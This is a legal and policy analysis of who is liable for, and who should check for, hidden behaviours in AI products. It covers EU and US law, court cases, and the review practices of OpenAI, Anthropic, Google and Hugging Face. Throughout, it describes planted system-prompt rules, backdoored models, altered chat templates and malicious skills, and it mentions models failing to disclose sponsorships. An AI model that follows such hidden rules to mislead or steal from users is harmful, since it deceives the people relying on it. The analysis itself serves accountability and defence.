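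The Act does not specify when people who alter someone else's model take on the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), they become its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

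Modifiers who cannot find out or estimate the original figure compare their own computation with a third of 10^25 operations if the model is one of the most powerful, and with a third of 10^23 otherwise. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication.

A system prompt can never meet this criterion, because writing one involves no training. The tax firm's share would be zero whatever rules it put in its prompt.

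Fine-tuning involves training, but far too little to reach the one-third threshold. A common estimate of the computation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text processed. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion pieces of text. That took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10^23. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs of 500 pieces each, going through them three times, it processes 4.5 million pieces. That takes about 2.2 × 10^17 operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

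Choosing a smaller model would not change the result, because N appears on both sides of the comparison. The firm would have to train on about 5 trillion pieces of text to reach the one-third threshold. Lazarus is even further from the threshold, since it rewrites fewer than ten neurons and its simplest version involves no training.

A regulator could try to rely on the underlying test instead, since the Commission describes the computing criterion only as indicative. A hidden command in a model that millions of agents use might significantly change its systemic risk, however little computation the edit took. This argument seems reasonable but untested, and the guidelines offer it little support, because the Commission reasons that a modification worth regulating will have used a lot of computation and data. The argument would not work against the tax firm, because a model that omits one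 tax credit is as general and capable as before.

These sums make the threshold look harder to defend than it is. Without one, thousands of small firms might have to work out whether each round of fine-tuning had made them model providers. Lowering it would not have protected the nurse, because becoming a provider does not usually oblige a firm to look for backdoors. A new provider has to document only its own modification, summarise the data it used and have a copyright policy for that data. Only someone who significantly modifies one of the most powerful models has to assess and reduce systemic risk.

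The guidelines don't settle who counts as the modifier when a firm fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid service. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, and in this arrangement the developer keeps the weights. The provider of a new downloadable model is the person who uploads it, not the site that hosts it. A developer that releases a model free under an open-source licence is exempt from much of the documentation, unless the model is among the most powerful, but must still publish a summary of the training content. This summary is unlikely to reveal a few hundred poisoned examples.

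### Compensation for defective software

Product liability lets an injured person claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The European Parliament and Council's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly treats software as a product.

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Until a correction in May 2026, the wording was "after 9 December", and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, still gives that date. The old directive covers only products supplied before 9 December, so without the correction neither directive would have covered a product first supplied on that day. The tax firm's existing GPT is under the old rules, which do not mention software. If the firm replaces it with a new plugin on 11 December, OpenAI's standard retirement date,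 the new rules will probably apply, provided that the member state concerned has put them into national law.

Even then, the nurse could not use them to recover the overpaid tax. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. It covers financial losses only when they result from one of these. Stealing a password does not destroy or corrupt data, so the victims of many malicious skills would need another legal basis for their claims.

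The directive could matter if the firm sold a chatbot that advised people on medicines, and a hidden rule made it omit a warning so that a user fell ill. The firm might reply that the harm came from information, not from a defective product. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice printed in a newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's recitals also state that information is not a product. A claimant could answer that the software's design is defective because it withholds a warning under a chosen condition. No court has decided which description fits a chatbot.

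If the software does count as defective, liability depends on each party's role.

| Party | When it would be liable to the injured user |
|---|---|
| Builder | When its product is defective, including because of a component it chose |
| Base-model developer | When the model itself was defective and made the product defective |
| Deployer that passes the product on | When no liable company in the EU can be identified and it fails to name its supplier within a month |
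| Deployer that puts its own name on the product | As if it were the manufacturer |
| Platform that lets consumers buy from traders | As for a deployer that passes the product on, but only if an average consumer would think the platform itself, or someone it controls, was the supplier |
| Volunteer who shared an altered model for free | Not under this directive |

A builder that unknowingly puts a volunteer's backdoored model in a commercial product is liable for the backdoor. Under the EU directive, the volunteer's part in this does not reduce the builder's liability as manufacturer. The builder can pursue another company that is liable under the directive, but the volunteer is not liable under it and may be impossible to identify.

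A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A firm's limited budget does not change this test. The medicines firm could not use this defence for a rule in its own prompt, because anyone with access to the prompt could read the rule. The outcome is hard to predict for a backdoor in downloaded weights. An expert for the builder could point to backdoored models that existing scanners had missed. An expert for the patient could reply that those scanners find most backdoors of some kinds, or that a tester who asked about the right medicine would have noticed the missing warning.

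A manufacturer can also lose the defence over time. The defence must hold for as long as the product stays under the manufacturer's control, which includes any time the company can still send out updates. If researchers publish a working detection method, a builder that keeps running the old model may lose its defence. Member states may also exclude the defence for certain kinds of product, or keep existing national laws that do so.

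Another defence is that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. This defence does not cover defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control, so a builder who added a harmful rule after the buyer's review could not rely on it.

The provisions on evidence may help victims most. A person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, which could include the system prompt and the fine-tuning data. The judge can protect trade secrets, but secrecy alone is not a reason to refuse disclosure. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows a defect is likely. The defendant can try to rebut either presumption.

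These rules only help people who already suspect something. Victims have three years to bring a claim, starting when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. This helps people harmed by a hidden behaviour. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, even if the trigger has only just appeared.

### Care over third-party components

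The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of hardware and software, comes closer to imposing a duty to check. Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, including free open-source ones, so that the components do not compromise the product's security. This duty would apply to a company that sells an agent built on a downloaded model, and it might require the company to scan the model and verify its source.

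Manufacturers do not have to comply with this article until 11 December 2027. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but they can report only those they have discovered. The regulation covers products and the remote services they need to work, so a chatbot that runs only on a website may fall outside it. Because the regulation deals with security, it is well suited to a skill that steals passwords but poorly suited to a missing tax credit.

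The 2026 amendments to the AI Act confirm that a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements will also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rules, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those rules.

### The company that offers the chatbot

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Jake Moffatt money lost because of a wrong answer from the airline's chatbot. Moffatt had asked about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

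The tribunal applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, under which a claimant must prove five things: the company owed a duty of care, its statement was wrong or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the claimant reasonably relied on it, and this reliance caused a loss. Moffatt proved all five. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

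This reasoning suits the nurse better than product liability does, because it allows compensation for purely financial loss. It also focuses on the company the customer dealt with, and the tribunal did not ask who had built the chatbot. If the payroll company presented the tax chatbot as part of its own service, a Canadian tribunal might well find that the company owed the nurse a duty of care.

The nurse would still have to prove negligence. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the airline's own website, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. The payroll company, by contrast, may have tested its chatbot carefully and still been misled by the results. A tribunal would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have tested the chatbot with questions about foreign income. That seems likely for a payroll company whose clients employ people from abroad, but much less likely if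 the trigger were a made-up phrase.

Any damages might be small. The damages in *Moffatt* were meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the wrong statement. If the nurse can still correct the tax return and get the overpaid tax back, they may be able to claim only the price of the review. *Moffatt* is also a small-claims decision that no other court has to follow.

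### The platform and the base-model developer

An American case tested whether responsibility might extend beyond the company that runs a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that any defendant had caused the death.

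The company argued that its app was a service, to which product liability does not apply. The court held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. A rule that withholds advice when a certain subject comes up could be a design choice, although the user receives only words. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution.

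The ruling is relevant to platforms because Character.AI lets users build and share characters. According to the complaint, these characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data, with some influence from what the user writes. The court held that the defendants owed a duty of care because releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Someone harmed by a malicious custom chatbot could make the same argument against its platform. But Garcia complained about features that the company had designed, while a planted rule comes from a builder who may have hidden it from the platform too.

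Google had not released the app, so its position was closer to a base-model developer's. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide of Son* (2025) quotes a Google spokesperson calling the two companies "entirely separate". The court still let two kinds of claim against Google continue.

One theory of liability treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that became defective as a result. The court said that using technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough to make Google liable. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and supplied computing power that the product could not exist without.

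The other claim was that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing. This requires actual knowledge, not just that a company should have known, and substantial help beyond routine services available to everyone. The court found the allegations sufficient because they described internal research into the dangers of Google's models, as well as services that Google had tailored to Character Technologies.

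Character AI and Google were unusually close. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the technology came out of Google, which later licensed it back and rehired key engineers. By contrast, a developer that rents the same model to thousands of builders could say that it only provides a routine service and knew nothing about the tax firm's rule. Its position would be weaker if somebody had reported the chatbot and the developer had done nothing. A person who plants a backdoor in a model and then publishes the model could not make that argument, because the component itself is defective.

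The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The ruling shows which arguments can survive an early challenge in one federal court, not which would win at trial.

Product liability in Florida generally excludes purely financial losses, so it would probably not be the nurse's best claim. The court also let Garcia proceed under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, partly because characters had insisted they were real people. That law requires a deceptive act, a causal link and actual damage, and the nurse might be able to show all three against the tax firm.

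### Federal enforcement and California's rule on autonomy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could act against the tax firm under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Omitting a fact can be deceptive if the omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. Many small losses can add up to substantial injury, and the nurse could not reasonably avoid a rule that nobody could see.

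The tax firm's conduct looks like straightforward deception. A case against the payroll company or the platform would be harder to make, unless the company being sued had promised checks it never carried out. A company that advertises every chatbot as "security tested" after a quick automated scan takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises nothing.

The FTC can also demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI and Character Technologies, to report on their companion chatbots, including how they test and monitor them for harm to children. Getting money back for victims is harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could not obtain repayments through its usual court procedure, so the FTC often has to use a slower one.

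Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The wording covers the base-model developer, the tax firm and the payroll company. The tax firm, for example, could not claim that its chatbot decided by itself to recommend the paid review.

The statute does not make anyone liable who was not liable before. The nurse must still prove the rest of the case, and each defendant can still dispute that it caused the loss or could have foreseen it. The payroll company could also argue that the tax firm was at fault, because that defence blames another company rather than the AI.

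## Who checks now, and the arguments over who should

The law rarely requires anyone to look for a hidden rule before it does harm, so most checking now depends on the policies of the companies that host custom chatbots and add-ons. These companies can check a product before they list it, after the builder changes it, and while people are using it. If they skip one of these checks, the tax firm can wait until that stage to add its rule about foreign income.

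### OpenAI's review of GPTs and plugins

When the GPT Store opened in 2024, OpenAI promised both human and automated review. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* now says only that OpenAI may check a GPT automatically before the builder shares it more widely. To change a published GPT, the builder edits a draft and selects "Update", and the guide describes no second check at that point. The nurse cannot view the settings and so would not know that anything had changed.

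OpenAI checks plugins more thoroughly. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, builders must verify their identity, and software scans the plugin's description and skills before a team reviews it. If the plugin connects to an outside server, the builder also supplies a test account, a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should not act.

The weakness is that the builder writes the test cases. The tax firm would submit five questions about ordinary domestic salaries, and the plugin would answer them all correctly. Reviewers can ask their own questions, but to catch the omission they would have to ask about foreign income and know that the answer should include a credit.

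OpenAI checks changes to a plugin's skills more closely than changes on a connected server. A builder who changes a skill must upload a new version of the plugin, which goes through its own checks and review. This would have hindered the attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills on another registry and added the harmful instructions six days later. OpenAI scans connected servers daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks. These scans appear to focus on each tool's description, so a scan would probably not flag the tax firm's server if it began to return a shortened list of credits under the same description.

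OpenAI monitors the calls ChatGPT makes to connected apps while people use them, and blocks known malicious domains. According to its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), it can also disable an app immediately and notify administrators. But it does not vet custom apps, which an organisation's administrator connects directly, and it tells organisations to evaluate third-party skills carefully. Some plugins carry an "OpenAI Verified" badge, which means OpenAI has reviewed their quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI warns that the badge does not replace an organisation's own privacy, security or vendor review.

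The tax firm's rule would clearly violate OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, which forbid builders to conceal a plugin's behaviour, try to redirect the conversation or serve advertisements. For now, builders may sell only physical goods through plugins, which seems to rule out a paid tax review. They also may not collect Social Security numbers. OpenAI can remove a plugin that breaks these rules, but only after someone notices the violation.

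### Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face

Google leaves more of the checking to its customers. It emails people asking them to review a shared skill before they install it. Administrators can also turn Gem sharing on or off, a setting listed alongside Google's *About the transition from Gems to skills*. These controls affect who receives an add-on but do not involve Google examining its contents.

Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic scans add-ons only for customers on its Enterprise plan, and Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning* confirms this. When someone on that plan uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Anthropic's model Claude reads it and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. A failed add-on stays blocked unless someone with the right permission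 allows it, and that approval covers only that version.

The scanner has large gaps even on the Enterprise plan. It skips add-ons that were present before the organisation turned it on, skills that staff create with Claude, and connected servers. It doesn't cover organisations with certain data arrangements, including those set up to comply with HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. It also doesn't scan skills that a company uploads through Anthropic's programming interface. For these, Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise* recommends a review checklist and version pinning, which means staying on a fixed version until someone approves a newer one.

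Anthropic also lets an organisation require its own review before a skill enters the shared library. Each new version goes through the same review, and everyone stays on the approved version until that review is finished. The tax firm therefore could not submit honest instructions and quietly replace them a week later, but it could still change anything the skill loads from the firm's own server.

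The scanner looks for add-ons built to misuse the access they receive, for instance by sending data where it shouldn't go. The tax firm's skill would need no special access and move no data, so it would probably pass. Anthropic warns that a pass "isn't a guarantee" of safety.

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and exposed passwords, according to its documentation. It also inspects pickle files, which can run a program when opened. It repeats the scans when a publisher changes the files. The scans look for dangerous code, so they don't detect a rule stored in a model's weights. They also raised no warning about the altered chat templates that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. Once people have downloaded a model, Hugging Face cannot see how it behaves on their computers.

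| Product | Before others use it | After a change | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom GPTs (OpenAI) | Possible automated check | No second check described | Users can report a GPT |
| Public plugins (OpenAI) | Identity check, automated scans and review team | New review for skills, daily scan for servers | OpenAI monitors connected apps and can disable them |
| Shared skills (Google) | Google asks the recipient to review | Attached files can change after that review | Nothing specific to skills described |
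| Third-party skills and plugins (Anthropic, Enterprise plan) | Automated scan, with optional review by the organisation | Same checks on the new version | The scanner does not run |
| Open-weight models (Hugging Face) | Automated file scans | Same scans on the new files | No view of models run elsewhere |

### What a builder may not tell the model to do

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish rules on how their models should treat builders' instructions. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, builders direct their applications within them, and users direct the model subject to both. Two of the new version's five values, honesty and human agency, count against the tax firm's rule. Honesty includes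 being truthful about what the model knows and does, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the order of authority and the absolute prohibitions essentially unchanged. The new version lists harmful instructions from users or builders as one of three sources of risk. Its highest-ranking rules, which no builder can override, now emphasise preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private information more than before. An instruction to send the nurse's figures to a stranger would clearly conflict with these rules. The instruction behind the missing tax credit might too, because deceiving customers is illegal, but the model would first have to detect the deception.

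Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples are too easy to teach the model much about hard cases, because several reasons all support the same answer. The tax firm's rule is a hard case because an honest firm could have written the same sentence.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares a builder to a relatively trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, but give the builder less benefit of the doubt the more harmful the instruction could be. Builders may restrict what Claude does, but may not turn it against its users. Whatever the builder's instructions, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and should refuse to manipulate them against their interests or to help break consumer protection law.

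If Claude followed this rule, it would at least tell the nurse that it could not advise on foreign tax credits. But the tax firm's instruction has a plausible business reason, since complicated returns often need a professional.

Models do not always follow these documents. In the flight-booking experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.1 usually failed to disclose the sponsorship, though both models are older than the current documents. A rule about instructions also cannot stop a behaviour that the builder trained into the weights or put on its own server.

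### Voluntary standards

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles and divides the work more explicitly than the companies' policies do. It defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system, which covers both the company that trained the base model and the tax firm. The payroll company is a system operator, the organisation that deploys the system.

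The code asks developers to test what they release, publish hashes of model components so others can verify them, and keep a record of changes to system prompts. It asks operators to test a system before deploying it, with the developers' support, and to monitor it afterwards for unexpected behaviour. An operator that uses a poorly documented component should be able to justify that choice in writing. Both developers and operators should re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use, and developers should treat a major update as a new version that needs fresh testing.

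ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. ETSI kept the code's 13 principles. A buyer can make the standard binding on a supplier by writing it into their contract.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a less prescriptive approach. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) recommends that organisations have policies for third-party risks, monitor the pre-trained models they use, and have systems assessed by independent assessors or by internal experts who did not build them. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists the integration of third-party components among 12 risks. An organisation can follow this guidance without deciding whether it or its supplier should have found a particular flaw.

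These standards would help an honest tax firm that had downloaded an altered model, because it would have to verify and test the file. They do much less against a dishonest firm, which can pass its own tests, publish a correct hash of its own backdoored file and leave its rule out of the record of changes. The UK code also gives no role to a marketplace that only lists other people's products, even though the marketplace may be the only independent party to see the product before the payroll company does.

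### Why developers see the duty as someone else's

People may not see work as theirs even when it has been formally assigned to them. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, universities and open-source projects. They asked about questions in responsible AI guidelines, such as how a system might cause harm. Many participants did not think that answering these questions was within their power, abilities or responsibilities.

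Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that different people make separately. Modularity lets an engineer use a component without understanding everything inside it, and publish one without knowing everything it will be used for. It also makes it easy to believe that checking for harm is the job of someone earlier or later in the chain.

The study supports only limited conclusions about hidden behaviours. Its 27 interviews can show that an attitude exists and how people explain it, but not what share of engineers hold it. Participants described their own work, and the researchers did not measure whether participants skipped checks. The study also predates custom GPTs and was about responsible AI in general, not deliberate sabotage.

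Still, companies have responded similarly to reports of hidden behaviours. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio accepted responsibility for altered chat templates, and OpenAI and Anthropic tell organisations to review third-party skills. Each position is defensible alone, but together they could leave the payroll company responsible for checking a product it cannot fully inspect. A rule that made everyone "share responsibility" would probably have the same result unless it gave each party specific tasks.

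### The builder

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi developed the principle, well known in the economics of law, that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a planted behaviour, that is the builder. The tax firm can prevent the harm at no cost by leaving the rule out. It also has the best access to evidence, since it holds the instructions, training examples and the code on its server, and it can withdraw or correct the chatbot at once.

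But the builder also has the most reason to lie. If the law required every builder to check for hidden behaviours, the tax firm would certify that it had found none. Honest competitors would pay for real tests, so the requirement might give the dishonest firm a price advantage.

A false certificate is still useful as evidence. Suppose the payroll company's contract requires the firm to state that the chatbot has no undisclosed instructions that work against users, and to keep every version of its system prompt. If somebody later finds the rule, the firm can't easily call it an oversight, and the saved prompts can show a court when it was added. This may deter firms with a reputation or assets to lose. It won't deter somebody using a false name, so OpenAI's identity check for plugin builders matters even though it reveals nothing about the plugin.

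The builder's duty to check works better against accidents and inherited backdoors, because an honest builder wants to find them. The builder chose the base model and knows the subject, so it can more easily notice that the answers about foreign income are wrong. But a builder's own checks cannot protect anyone from a dishonest builder, so somebody independent has to check as well.

### The base-model developer

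If the tax firm uses a hosted model, its instructions pass through the developer's servers, and the developer can end the firm's access. The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful instructions more often. That improves every chatbot that runs on the model, and no other party can protect so many users with a single change.

However, the developer may not be able to tell which instructions are harmful, because it does not know who owns the review service or which credits the nurse is entitled to. To find out, it would have to investigate thousands of businesses and read instructions that many of them regard as trade secrets. It would also risk offending its paying customers, most of whom are honest. A developer that has released an open-weight model doesn't have even this access, because others run the model on their own computers.

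These objections apply to making the developer responsible for every product, but not to narrower duties. A developer can train its model to refuse plainly harmful instructions, such as an order to lie about medicines, and can investigate when somebody reports a builder. If it releases open weights, it can publish hashes and the original chat template so others can detect an altered copy.

The developer also has the best evidence about flaws in its own model. CrowdStrike, for example, could not tell from outside why DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code for certain groups. The developer has some incentive to play down such a flaw, so outside testing is still necessary. But it would be unreasonable to expect each small firm that builds on the model to repeat CrowdStrike's tests.

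### The platform

A platform's operator can see patterns that no single buyer can. In both studies of malicious skills, one or two actors had published more than half of them. A company considering one of those skills would have seen one harmless-looking product, but the registry's operator could see dozens of similar ones from the same account.

Checking is also cheaper when a platform does it. The scan by Etteib and colleagues cost roughly a fortieth of a cent per skill. People then had to review the flagged skills, which is much slower, but a platform needs to do that only once. If 500 companies each spent three hours reading the same skill, they would spend 1,500 hours on work that one reviewer could do in three. A platform can also quickly stop distributing a product, as Vercel did with the cloned Paperclip skills.

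A platform has a reputation to protect, but it also benefits from a large catalogue and may prefer not to take responsibility for it. Novaknown quotes terms for Anthropic's directory under which the company is "not obligated to monitor" what developers list.

One argument against making platforms check is that people may trust the result too much. If the payroll company sees a badge and skips its own tests, a weak check could leave the nurse worse off than no check at all. False alarms are another problem. A platform that feared liability might reject every prompt its software flagged, including the many written by honest small firms.

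A platform can reduce both problems. It can state exactly what it checked, for example by marking a skill as "scanned for password theft, advice not tested" instead of "verified". It can also have a person review alarms, as OpenAI does when it lets builders appeal automated findings about their tools. Neither measure would give a platform the expertise to judge tax advice, so someone who knows tax still has to test the product.

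Microsoft's marketplace for VS Code, its code editor, already gives programmers more than this. According to Novaknown, Microsoft charges nothing to scan every extension for malware, sign each one, and uninstall bad extensions from users' computers after blocking them. Uninstalling would have helped people who had installed the Paperclip clones, because removing the clones from the registry left their copies in place.

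### The deployer

The payroll company knows things that OpenAI does not, such as which workers have lived abroad. It understands payroll taxes and can check the chatbot's answers against the official rules. It can also decide which permissions the chatbot receives and whether to offer it at all. Because it loses money if its customers are angry, it has little reason to hide the tax firm's rule before an incident, though it may have reason to play down its own failure afterwards.

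The company may also have better evidence than the tax firm once people start using the chatbot. Builders can't read users' conversations with their GPTs, but OpenAI's compliance system gives an organisation access to conversations in its managed workspace. Logs of connected apps can show what an app received and returned. OpenAI aims to deliver nearly all log entries within 30 minutes and keeps the files for 30 days. If the workers use the chatbot in the company's workspace, the company could compare its answers to people with and without foreign income. The company would have to save the logs itself, because the nurse may not discover the mistake for months.

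Reading those logs means reading workers' private tax questions. A payroll company might reasonably decide that it shouldn't, and the nurse might agree. The company could instead test the chatbot with invented taxpayers, or ask workers for permission to review a small sample.

The deployer also cannot read a public GPT's settings or control the base model. Novaknown reports a similar problem on Anthropic's cheaper Team plan, where administrators can see the names of skills employees create but not the skill files, and have no audit logs. If the law made deployers responsible for finding hidden rules without giving them access, they would be liable for failures they had little chance of preventing.

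It would be fairer to make each party responsible for checking what it has access to. The payroll company can test the chatbot on the hundred or so circumstances that complicate a tax return, limit the chatbot's permissions, and repeat the tests after each announced change. A large client might also have enough bargaining power to insist that a reviewer see the system prompt in confidence, but a small one would probably have to accept the firm's standard terms or go elsewhere.

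### Small firms and volunteers

Small firms are often in the weakest position because they have the least access and the fewest staff. Novaknown points out that Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of two or more, while the Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats. To get the scanner, a company with ten employees would have to pay for twice as many seats as it has people. Otherwise, Anthropic advises using skills from trusted sources and auditing anything else thoroughly, which Novaknown describes as a security team's job "handed to companies that do not have one".

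The cost of the scan probably doesn't justify this difference. Anthropic's scanner may cost much more to run than the one Etteib and colleagues built, and Anthropic would also have to answer customers' questions about the results. But even at 100 times the researchers' cost, a scan would cost less than three cents. It therefore seems more reasonable to ask Anthropic to include a basic scan in every plan than to expect every ten-person company to hire someone who can audit code.

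Small builders can also afford some testing. A builder would need nearly 3,200 questions to be fairly sure of noticing the foreign-income rule. At the price Rodriguez and colleagues paid, writing and judging those questions would cost about $8, plus the cost of running the chatbot. It is harder to find someone who knows which credits should appear in the answers. A small firm that sells tax advice ought to have such a person, but a small café that installs a bookkeeping skill probably does not.

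Many of the volunteers who republish compressed open-weight models, usually for no pay, would stop if they had to test every copy for hidden behaviours, and users would have fewer models to choose from. An attacker posing as a volunteer would ignore the requirement.

It would be more reasonable to ask volunteers only for what they already know: which model they started from, how they converted it, and whether they changed the chat template. The host could then automatically compare the template with the original and show people any differences before they download the file. The comparison wouldn't find a backdoor in the weights. The company that sells a product built on the copy would have to do the remaining tests, which is consistent with the EU's product liability rules. A company that cannot afford those tests can use the developer's original release instead, though it may need a more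 expensive computer to run it.
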